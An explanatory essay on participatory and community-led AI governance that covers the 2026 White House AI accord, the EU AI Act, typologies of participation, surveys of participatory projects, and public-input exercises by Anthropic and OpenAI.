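# Participatory and community-led approaches to trustworthy AI: who shapes AI governance outside large companies

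## Who decides about AI now, and where the idea of participation comes from

Participatory AI covers projects in which people outside the development team can influence decisions about an AI system or about the rules for such systems. They may be benefit claimants whose payments depend on an algorithm, speakers of a language that translation software handles badly, residents a city picks by lot to study a question, or volunteers who build a model in public. A project is community-led if the group concerned started and directs it; otherwise a company, an agency or a research team has invited the group in. A few companies and governments now make most decisions about AI. Affected people, those whose lives a system changes whether or not they use it, seldom have a formal role in these decisions.

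### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, illustrates how decisions about AI are made at the top. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. They promised four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility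 of making the steps law later.

The drafting took about a week. According to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and he circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped with the wording. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

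The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines for their pledges. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

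No trade union, consumer group, civil rights organisation, city or state signed the accord. No foreign government signed it either, though people all over the world use these companies' models. People who live near data centres came up that day as opponents to win over, and Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). His objection seems right, and it also applies to the auditors, since each company hires its own. A wider group would not necessarily have written a better accord, because keeping a model from breaking into other people's computers is a technical problem, and specialists may well be the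 right people to draft the standards for it. But a person harmed by one of these models has no standing under the accord to ask for anything, and neither does an organisation acting for that person.

### Where an outsider could have a say

An AI system has what engineers call a lifecycle, in which people choose the problem, gather data, train the system, test it, deploy it and monitor it in use. In a hypothetical but typical case, a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a month for help with rent and has enough staff to check 500 of them closely. It wants a tool that ranks the claims by how likely each is to contain an error, so that staff can check the likeliest first.

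The first decision is what counts as the problem. The office wants to find people who receive too much. It could use much the same records and the same technique to find people who receive too little, and a claimants' organisation would probably ask for that, or ask whether the office needs a tool at all. The next decision concerns the data, which here are old claims and the results of old checks. If inspectors used to check single parents more often than others, the files will contain more errors by single parents even if single parents make no more mistakes than anyone else. A caseworker with twenty years' experience may know about these uneven checks when an engineer who has only the spreadsheet may not.

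In training, a computer adjusts the tool until its scores fit the past results. Outsiders can add little to the computation, though they may have firm views on whether the tool should use a claimant's postcode or nationality. Testing is less technical than it looks. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 claims contain a serious error, and that the 500 highest-ranked claims include 200 of those. Staff who check these 500 will catch two thirds of the errors, but 300 people who did nothing wrong will also have their claims investigated, perhaps while their rent is due. No calculation can settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, and the people whose payments would be delayed have an obvious interest in the answer.

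When the tool is deployed, someone has to decide whether a high score only moves a file up the pile or stops a payment, and whether the office tells the claimant why. Oversight continues for as long as the tool is in use. The supplier updates it, the office extends it to disability claims, and people in the waiting room may notice a pattern of wrongful delays well before it appears in the monthly statistics.

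Researchers seem to disagree about where in this sequence participation usually happens. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Delgado and colleagues which found that most participatory efforts come late, after developers have made the core decisions about a system's architecture. *To be truly participative*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), places most participation early, in design, data collection and model development, and finds much less of it in deployment and monitoring. The disagreement may partly come from different reference points, since a workshop held after the architecture is settled but before launch could count as either late or early. If so, the two accounts agree more than they seem to, and few outsiders take part either in deciding whether and what to build or once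 the system is running. The essay's author, who has done fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, describes participatory processes that ended at launch, after which control returned to whoever had built or commissioned the system.

The welfare office's tool is a small system with one owner. Participation is harder with general-purpose models, the large models that companies train once and then use for many tasks. Elmqvist and colleagues put the cost of training the largest at more than a billion dollars, and conclude that no community-based process can realistically overcome barriers of that size. They therefore concentrate on systems that people build on top of such models and adapt to a school, a farm or a factory. This is a sensible place to look for results, but a welfare office that builds its tool on a general-purpose model also takes on the choices the model's maker made about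 data and behaviour, and claimants can bargain only over what the office adds.

Because of that limit, it matters whether people are shaping one system or the rules for all systems. If claimants persuade the office to drop postcodes from its ranking, they have made a definite change, but the office in the next town can carry on as before. A law on benefit tools would apply to every office in the country. The White House accord is also a wider rule of this kind, although it covers only its six signatories. Participation in rule-making can affect more systems, but it tends to be more abstract, and it is harder to trace a clause back to what a particular person said.

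Participatory AI also differs from using AI to run public consultations. If a city uses a language model to summarise 5,000 comments on a new bus route, residents are taking part in a decision about the bus route. They would be taking part in a decision about AI only if they had some say over whether the city uses the model or how it works.

### Where the methods come from

People argued about who controls new technology at work long before anyone spoke of participatory AI. In the 1970s, Scandinavian employers were bringing computers into factories and offices, and trade unions feared that the machines would replace their members or make their jobs less skilled. Researchers began working with the unions on alternatives. Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, where part of this tradition developed, describe its central idea as mutual learning, in which designers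 learn how people do the work and workers learn what the technology could do. The researchers also wanted computers to be tools for skilled workers, whereas the usual approach treated the system as a fixed structure that workers had to fit into.

The best-known project, UTOPIA, began in 1981. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark joined the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design computer tools for newspaper typographers, whose craft the new page-making systems threatened. The typographers tried out mock-ups and said what they would need a good tool to do. Their union could bargain with employers over the same machines, so they didn't depend on the designers' goodwill. Elmqvist and colleagues say that workers resisted change less because they had influence over it. That is plausible, but the claim comes from advocates of reviving the method, and strong unions and labour laws might account for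 much of the effect.

Participatory action research has different and more openly revolutionary origins. In Colombia in the early 1970s, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda and his colleagues studied the history of land conflicts together with peasant organisations that were then fighting for land, and gave them the findings to use in the struggle. A decade earlier in Brazil, the educator Paulo Freire had taught adults to read by starting from words that mattered in their lives and discussing why those lives were as they were. Brazil did not let illiterate people vote, so these classes could add to the electorate. After the coup of 1964, the military government jailed Freire, who then went into exile. Both men wanted poor people to investigate their own situation so they could change it, and saw research that only extracted information from them as part of the problem.

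People with more modest aims later adopted methods from both traditions. In *Participatory AI?*, a short essay on the field's mixed origins, Young (2025) says that participatory design has drifted from empowering workers towards improving products for a particular setting, such as by adapting a language model to another culture. This work suits technology companies, but it focuses on users more than on everyone the product affects, and it gives participants few chances to question the product's premise. Young says it can feel extractive. This is a serious criticism, because a workshop may look just like the Scandinavian original even though its participants have no union and nothing to bargain with.

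Young is less critical of participatory action research, which education, social work and urban planning have used since at least the 1970s. In Young's account, it still has a strong commitment to moving decisions to the people a project most directly affects, so the common complaint that participation has lost its political aims fits the design tradition better. Participatory action research is hard to scale because it relies on long relationships and tends to produce small, custom systems, whereas a commercial model serves a great many communities at once. Young also names a third source, the political philosophy of deliberation, from which citizens' assemblies come. The field took Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, which ranks kinds of participation by how much power they hand over, from American city planning.

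### What "trustworthy AI" means in policy

Governments came to participation differently, as one part of a larger programme for "trustworthy AI". In policy, the phrase refers to qualities that a system and the organisations behind it should have, whether or not people trust them. The OECD's AI Principles, which member governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, name five: benefit to people and the planet; respect for human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. The Principles urge all "stakeholders", including people affected by AI systems as well as those who build or run them, to engage in the responsible stewardship of AI. The Principles do not legally bind governments or give a benefit claimant, for example, the right to a hearing.

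In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Under the requirement on diversity and fairness, the group advised developers to consult the people a system may affect and to keep asking for their views after deployment. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in its stated purpose.

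*To be truly participative* also states that the Act requires stakeholder involvement, but the 2024 text is mostly weaker than that. Article 95 lists stakeholder participation in design among the possible aims of voluntary codes of conduct. Public bodies that deploy certain high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, but only a recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, mentions that they "could" involve representatives of affected groups. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work, but this duty is only to inform them.

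A tool that helps a public office judge eligibility for benefits would very probably count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to simplify compliance, which keep the law's main provisions according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The obligations for the Annex III categories stay the same but now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

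The EU AI Act gives outside groups a standing place in an Advisory Forum, whose members come from industry, small companies, civil society and academia. The Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the members elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI analytics company to represent commercial views. The Forum advises the Commission and the board of member states, but neither has to follow its advice.

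## Influence: telling a share in decisions from consultation

People have decision influence if there is a documented way for their input to change the decision. An organisation that asks for views but keeps the whole decision for itself is holding a consultation. This definition of influence is easier to test than the everyday phrase "taking part in a decision", which covers too many different arrangements to be of much use. For instance, a member of the EU's Advisory Forum can put a claimants' group's complaint to the European Commission, and the Commission can read it and carry on as before. In everyday speech, the claimants have perhaps still taken part in a decision.

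Influence means being able to change a decision, whether or not the decision changes. Suppose the welfare office agrees in writing to follow a claimants' panel on whether its ranking tool may keep using postcodes, and the panel votes to allow them. The tool stays the same, but the panel had influence because the opposite vote would have removed the postcodes. Now suppose there is no panel, and a manager happens to read a claimant's letter and drops the postcodes. The letter changed the tool, but this was still consultation, because the claimant had no means of bringing the change about and can't count on it next time. A duty to answer recommendations in public lies somewhere between these cases. It doesn't oblige the office to change anything, but it makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing, so it seems fair to call it weak influence.

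The definition counts only documented influence because outsiders can't check the rest. This excludes the influence of an experienced caseworker whose manager always listens, even though that caseworker may affect the tool more than any panel does. It also disadvantages small groups that do most of their business by talking.

### Three ways to sort participation

Sherry Arnstein's ladder came out of American programmes of the 1960s that required cities to involve poor residents in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. Arnstein had advised the federal housing department on resident participation and thought many cities were involving residents only for show. Her 1969 ladder has eight rungs, and the table applies them to the welfare office, starting with the rung that gives people the least power.

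| Rung | What it means | At the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support for their plan | Claimants sit on a panel that exists to endorse the tool |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat complaints as a problem with the residents | Claimants who object get a course on managing paperwork |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A leaflet explains the tool |
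| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views and promise nothing | A survey asks what claimants think of the tool |
| 5. Placation | A few residents get seats, and officials can outvote them | Two claimants join a board of twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under agreed rules | A joint board sets the rules, and neither side can change them alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a majority or a veto over a programme | Claimants can stop the tool |
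| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | A claimants' organisation runs the checks and hires the engineers |

Arnstein's ladder of participation classes manipulation and therapy as non-participation, informing, consultation and placation as degrees of tokenism, and everything from partnership upwards as degrees of citizen power. Influence over decisions usually begins at partnership, although two claimants on a divided board may sometimes cast the deciding votes. Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, since neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. A bigger difficulty is that a ladder implies that the highest level of participation is always the best.

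The political scientist Archon Fung dropped that assumption in 2006 and asked three separate questions: who takes part, how they deliberate, and what authority they hold. The participants may be whoever turns up, a random sample of residents, or the paid staff of interest groups. They may only listen, state a preference, or argue with one another and change their minds. They may learn something but have no authority, give advice, or make the decision.

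Suppose the welfare office runs an open online poll and promises to obey the result, while the office in the next town picks twenty claimants at random, gives them four weekends to study the evidence and asks only for advice. The poll ranks well above the panel on Arnstein's ladder. The comparison is mixed on Fung's questions, because the poll has more authority, but people who are afraid of the office may not vote, and those who do may never hear about the 300 claimants whom the tool would wrongly send for investigation. Fung thought that consultation sometimes suits a problem better than citizen control does. He was probably right, but the argument is convenient for whoever holds the power, so an organisation that relies on it ought to explain why consultation is better suited to its own decision.

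In 2022, Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues divided participation in machine learning into work, consultation and justice. Participation as work covers people who label images or whose clicks and posts train a system, often without knowing it and usually without pay. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views at particular moments. Participation as justice means lasting relationships in which the people a system may harm share power over its aims. The category of work is the useful addition because almost everyone online has helped to make AI, a situation that neither Arnstein nor Fung had to address. On a loose enough definition, billions of people already "participate" in AI.

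Sloane and colleagues also warned of participation-washing, which means presenting a process as inclusive when participants could not change the outcome. A company that tells people it will read their comments but make the decision itself has accurately described a consultation. If it later announces that the public shaped its product, it is participation-washing, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

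### Two counts of participatory projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) studied what AI researchers do when they say they work with stakeholders. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and the proceedings of leading AI conferences, first for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" alongside AI or machine learning, then for broader terms such as "deliberation" and "human-centered". They kept the 80 papers that described the design of an AI system with participatory techniques, and left out those that only called for participation or criticised it.

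They sorted the projects on a four-step scale. At the lowest step, a team consults people, for instance by having them rank some options. At the second, it includes them in discussing options that somebody else has set. At the third, it collaborates with them on new designs. At the top, the participants own the process, which means they shape both how it runs and what it produces.

Most of the 80 projects only consulted participants. All of them let participants shape the user interface, such as the way a system explains its results, but only eight gave them a say in the model itself, such as which features it uses or how high a score has to be before it counts. Eight involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases. Sixty-eight projects used methods such as surveys or role-play to draw out preferences or values, and 57 of those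 met people only once. Three kept community members involved from beginning to end, and none let them rule out AI.

That last figure is less damning than it looks, because a team that participants had talked out of using AI would have had no AI system to write about and could hardly have appeared in the sample. Delgado and colleagues make much the same point. This doesn't explain the other figures.

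They also invited 23 of the papers' authors to be interviewed, and 12 agreed, seven of them academics. The interviewees had generally wanted to do more than their deadlines and budgets allowed. One who worked in industry said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are not so sure, because a token exercise can take people's time and use up the chance for a better one.

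Many teams used stand-ins. Teachers role-played children, and company employees spoke for groups they resembled. Some teams trained a model on a person's choices and had it vote for them. In one project on allocating resources, participants' priorities shifted while they were still comparing options, so a model of their views would have been out of date almost immediately. Either kind of stand-in may well improve a design, but it gives no influence to the people it represents, who can't correct it when it misrepresents their views.

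Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, arrived at what looks like the opposite picture. His atlas of participatory AI holds 131 projects and builds on an earlier review of 95. It classes 39 of the 131 as community-led, 26 as co-design and 22 as participatory governance. Only six are public consultations. Participants had a part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, whereas they took part in training in 16 and in model development in nine. (A project can count at several stages.)

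Most of the difference comes from the atlas's rule for including projects. Mushkani includes a project only if public documents show a mechanism through which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff can influence decisions, and he leaves out user testing that lacks one. If 150 of 200 projects only asked for views and the other 50 gave participants a vote, a search of research papers might find that three quarters of them consult. An atlas with Mushkani's rule would list only the 50 with a vote and contain almost no consultation, even though the projects were the same. The atlas is therefore not evidence that practice has improved since 2023.

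The two collections also cover different kinds of work. Delgado and colleagues read papers by people designing systems, while Mushkani looked mainly at public, civic and humanitarian projects, including some that oversee AI without building any. This helps to explain why problem formulation is so common in the atlas, since a community that starts its own project has chosen its own problem.

Mushkani's inclusion rule also admits some borderline cases where participation "can be inferred" from governance documents, such as a city's entry in a public register of algorithms that records some oversight. Such an entry may show only that the city informed its residents, which is Arnstein's third rung. He marks 24 records as doubtful enough to need review, and nine of these are participatory governance or public consultation, so the count of 22 governance projects may be somewhat too high.

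He acknowledges that he searched mainly in English and German, and that the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya supply 71 of the 131 records. He calls the atlas "a map of documented legibility" and says its figures describe the dataset, not how common each kind of participation is. The atlas therefore doesn't show that 30 per cent of participatory AI is community-led.

The two counts do agree that outsiders seldom have a say in the model. Participants had one in eight of the 80 papers, or 10 per cent. In the atlas, 12 per cent of projects had participation in training and 7 per cent in model development. This finding is probably sound, because two collections with such different biases would not be expected to match. Leaving outsiders out is sometimes harmless, since few people want to adjust a training run. But Delgado and colleagues' eight papers include projects where participants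 helped to set the threshold for a decision, and the welfare office's choice of threshold determines how many innocent people it will investigate.

### A hard case: the public writes rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, ran an experiment to involve the public directly in shaping an AI model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method it calls Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, the "constitution", and during training a grader model repeatedly picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle. These choices shape what the model learns. Anthropic's employees had compiled the original list, and the experiment replaced it with one from the public.

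For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had become confused and submitted off-topic statements. Screening made the exercise workable, but only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT at the time, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public that the sample was meant to represent.

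The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. In this case, they could add statements after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing list. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements by itself, using criteria agreed with Anthropic, and 275 remained. Much of what it removed was duplicate or nonsense, but it also removed statements about what the product should be able to do and at least one about who should be allowed to use it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, cites a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. The proposal may be a bad one, but it was about deployment, and the process accepted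 only ideas about how a chatbot talks. Pandey and Saxena use the term "legibility trap" for records that keep the input an institution can process and drop the input that would constrain it, and the term fits this risk well.

To choose among the 275, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by how they had voted. For each statement *s*, the score multiplies the estimated shares of the two groups that agree with it:

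GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

In the raw data, group A had 708 members and group B had 386. Suppose 90 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B support a statement. Overall, 72 per cent of participants support it, enough to win a simple majority vote, but its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The cut-off was 0.723, so it fails. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74 and passes.

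The score stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only minorities that show up as a voting group. If one participant in thirty depends on a screen reader, and these people are spread over both groups, the other participants can still outvote them every time.

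The score also favours statements that people already agree on. A statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights failed for lack of consensus across the groups, as did one that it should put personal liberty before collective welfare. The final list also gives no guidance on trading one principle off against another, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model. This is odd for a democratic exercise, since trade-offs are where a public vote would seem to be most needed.

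The organisers chose the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that…". About half the concepts in the finished public version overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

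Anthropic trained two fairly small models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public version and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, a difference that Anthropic calls clear but small. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard version on harmlessness. That preference was equivalent to about 53 wins in every 100 comparisons, which Huang and colleagues describe as only just significant. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained why it wasn't, and the standard version refused to answer.

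Nobody measured whether the model trained on the public's principles followed them. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct test, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, still described the question as uninvestigated. The organisers also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic thinks was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on principles from the public without becoming less capable, but it gives only weak evidence that the model behaves as the public voted.

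The participants had real influence over the experimental model, within limits that the organisers set. The organisers had told them that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did. Different votes would have produced a different constitution, by a formula that anyone can check. But the organisers chose the population, the platform, the moderation criteria, the cut-off and the wording, and the published procedure has no step at which participants approve the final list. On Fung's questions, the sample was fairly broad, but people voted without discussing anything.

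The participants had much less influence over Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research. This affected a widely used product, but Anthropic chose which principle to take and could have taken none, so for its products the exercise was a consultation. The same votes by the same 1,002 people therefore count as both a share in decisions and a consultation, and the claim that "the public helped to write the rules" is true or misleading depending on which model the speaker means.

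### Why companies seldom go further

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public*, asking what stood in the way of participation. Many interviewees were already interested in participation, so the sample should, if anything, overstate how common it is. Even so, most could name methods more easily than projects they had run. The most common method was asking outside specialists for feedback on a product.

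The interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to quantify. It is often nobody's job, and few staff have worked with community groups. Companies also see little to gain from publishing what they learn, which some regard as intellectual property. With a general-purpose model, it is also hard to identify the relevant public or give people anything definite to discuss. Only this last obstacle comes from the technology, while the others are matters of budget and priorities that executives could change.

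One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described a company's reasoning as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine". A firm that can send back an answer it dislikes still makes the whole decision itself, and if it advertises the exercise, it is participation-washing. Groves and colleagues conclude that participants in these companies' projects had no decision-making power. However, they place citizens' juries, one of the methods interviewees mentioned, among the degrees of citizen power on Arnstein's ladder. That seems too high, because a jury whose verdict a company can ignore is at the level of consultation, however well it deliberates.

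The interviews are now about four years old, and companies have since gathered much more public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read five to 20 sample requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

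OpenAI's researchers used the disagreements to draft proposals for changing the Spec, partly by hand and partly with another model. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the proposals that OpenAI declined or deferred concerned erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. There may be good reasons for caution on both. As OpenAI points out, participants judged single conversations, and they had no occasion to consider how mass political persuasion might affect an election. But the company weighed those reasons without the participants, and it didn't go back to ask them whether its proposals matched what they had meant. It also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so public input had the least influence on the most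 important rules.

In 2023, Anthropic kept closely to the public's votes when it wrote a constitution for an experimental model, while OpenAI later adopted a few suggestions, on its own terms, in the document that guides products used by hundreds of millions of people. It isn't obvious which exercise gave the public more. A small change to a default that affects so many people may well do more good than a constitution for a research model, but OpenAI's participants had no control over whether that change was made.

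Anthropic itself hasn't repeated the experiment for its main document. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which explains the company's reasoning at length, whereas the old one listed separate principles. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and mentions no public process. The new format may also make a public process harder to run, since people can vote on separate principles much more easily than on a long chain of reasoning.

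The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has helped design citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on a 2023 grant programme for public input, thinks AI companies now lack only the will to give the public a say. In her August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This weakens the complaint that consulting the public costs too much. But those interviews were about how people use AI and what they hope for from it, and however many people answer, the company still decides what to do with the answers. Making the answers binding would require the company to give up some of that control. Landemore also takes the lower bias scores of 2023 as evidence that public input can improve a model. They are some evidence, but they come from one test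 on one pair of models, and nobody worked out which of the public's principles made the difference.

Some companies have paid more attention to discussion. Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum about how chatbots should treat their users, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* reports the views of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they deliberated. A later Stanford forum, on AI agents, involves several companies. In Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, a PayPal executive hopes for perspectives that "can help shape the future of agentic commerce". On Fung's question of how people deliberate, forums like these do better than an online vote. On his question about authority, they do not by themselves give participants any power over decisions, and the PayPal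 executive's statement does not commit the company to act on what participants say.

### Four questions for any claim of participation

The classifications take some learning, but a reader who comes across a claim that an AI project was participatory can get most of the way with four questions:

1. Which decision could the participants change? "The design of the tool" is too vague to check, whereas "whether the tool uses postcodes" is not.
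2. At which stage did they come in? A panel that first meets after the welfare office has signed a contract can't decide whether to buy the tool.
3. By what route did their input reach the decision? It might be a vote, a veto, a seat on a board or a published formula. "We listened" is not a route.
4. What happens if the answer is no?

The decision in OpenAI's exercise was how to word the Model Spec, which already existed when participants joined. Staff or a model wrote proposals based on the participants' rankings, and internal reviewers accepted or refused each one. If participants rejected a rule and the reviewers disagreed, the rule stayed as it was. The exercise was therefore a consultation, and OpenAI describes it openly enough for readers to see this.

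Organisers leave the fourth question unanswered more often than the others. In the 2023 experiment, a participant who thought Anthropic shouldn't build the chatbot at all could not have changed that decision by voting for any of the statements. The welfare office could answer that it will scrap the tool if the panel objects, that it will delay the tool for six months and publish its reasons, or that it will go ahead regardless. Even the last answer would help a claimant decide whether to give up four weekends.

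## The arguments for wider participation and the objections to them

Advocates of wider participation mostly rely on three arguments for giving people more influence over an AI system: the system affects them, they know things its developers don't, and a powerful organisation needs someone independent to keep it in check. Advocates also argue that participation builds trust, but that is a claim about effects, which has to be tested by studies. They often fail to distinguish the three main arguments, which matters because the arguments support including different people and giving them different amounts of power.

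### A disputed triage model

Suppose 200 people come to a hospital's emergency department each day, and ten of them will become dangerously ill within hours although they look fairly well on arrival. The hospital buys a model that scores every arrival on age, medical history and first readings such as pulse and blood pressure. Staff immediately examine everyone who scores above a cut-off, and the rest wait. A high cut-off flags 20 people, including six of the ten. Lowering it flags 50 people, including nine of the ten, but the other 41 did not need to be seen first, and everyone else waits longer because of them.

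The supplier's engineers prefer the high cut-off because 30 per cent of its flags are right, against 18 per cent for the low one. They expect staff to start ignoring a model that is wrong four times in five. They also want staff to follow the scores, because they can't measure how well the model works if nurses keep changing the order.

The nurses want to be able to override the triage tool. They say that on busy nights they take the first readings late, when rest or a painkiller has already made a sick person look stable, and the engineers' data don't show this. A local group for people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, wants the low cut-off because its members can be very ill while their pulse and blood pressure look normal. A man with a broken wrist who has already waited five hours would want a higher one.

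### Affectedness

The argument from affectedness has three premises:

1. People should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them.
2. Decisions about AI systems greatly affect people outside the organisations that make them.
3. Present arrangements give those people no say, or far too little.

If all three are true, those people should have more of a say in decisions about AI.

The idea that people should have a say in what affects them dates back at least to the emperor Justinian's law code, which contained the maxim "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Political theorists call the modern version the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many trace it to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but almost immediately pointed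 out that it had troubling consequences. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, apply the same idea to AI, arguing that individuals and communities should take a meaningful part in developing and governing the systems that shape their lives.

Giving people a say can be the wrong remedy, though. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a small minority may lack the votes to defend its interests. If all 200 of the day's patients voted on the cut-off, the two or three with sickle cell disease would probably lose, and they would do better with an enforceable right to prompt treatment. Joseph Carens makes a similar point about immigration, where he thinks the content of the decisions matters more than who takes part in them.

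This objection is strong when a right can settle the matter. But a hospital can't work out from a right to prompt treatment whether to flag 20 people or 50, since either choice makes somebody wait. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why people turn to democracy in such cases. The hospital could justify a rule if anyone could prove it correct. Reasonable people disagree and nobody has that proof, so advocates of democracy hope that a fair procedure can justify the rule instead.

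Steingrüber and Baum, who are discussing the values that developers build into AI in general, are not sure that it can. Experts have a procedure of their own, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An expert lists the moral views that might be right, gives each a probability, scores the options under each view, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose the hospital's ethicist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that only missed illness matters and a 40 per cent chance that long waits matter as well. The ethicist gives the low cut-off 9 points if only illness matters and 4 if waiting matters too, and gives the high cut-off 6 and 7:

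Low cut-off: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0

High cut-off: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4

The low cut-off wins, but it loses 6.0 to 6.6 if the ethicist swaps the two probabilities. The method is useful for showing what a decision depends on. However, someone still has to choose the probabilities and the points, and the patients can reasonably ask why that should be the ethicist.

Steingrüber and Baum also connect the need for a say in how an AI behaves to coercion. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily use another assistant or walk to the shop. They suggest that keeping several differently designed AIs available could remove much of the problem. That may work for chatbots, but someone who arrives by ambulance can't choose a hospital whose triage model uses a different cut-off. Patients therefore have a stronger claim to a say over the triage model than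 most people have over a chatbot, even though the chatbot has far more users.

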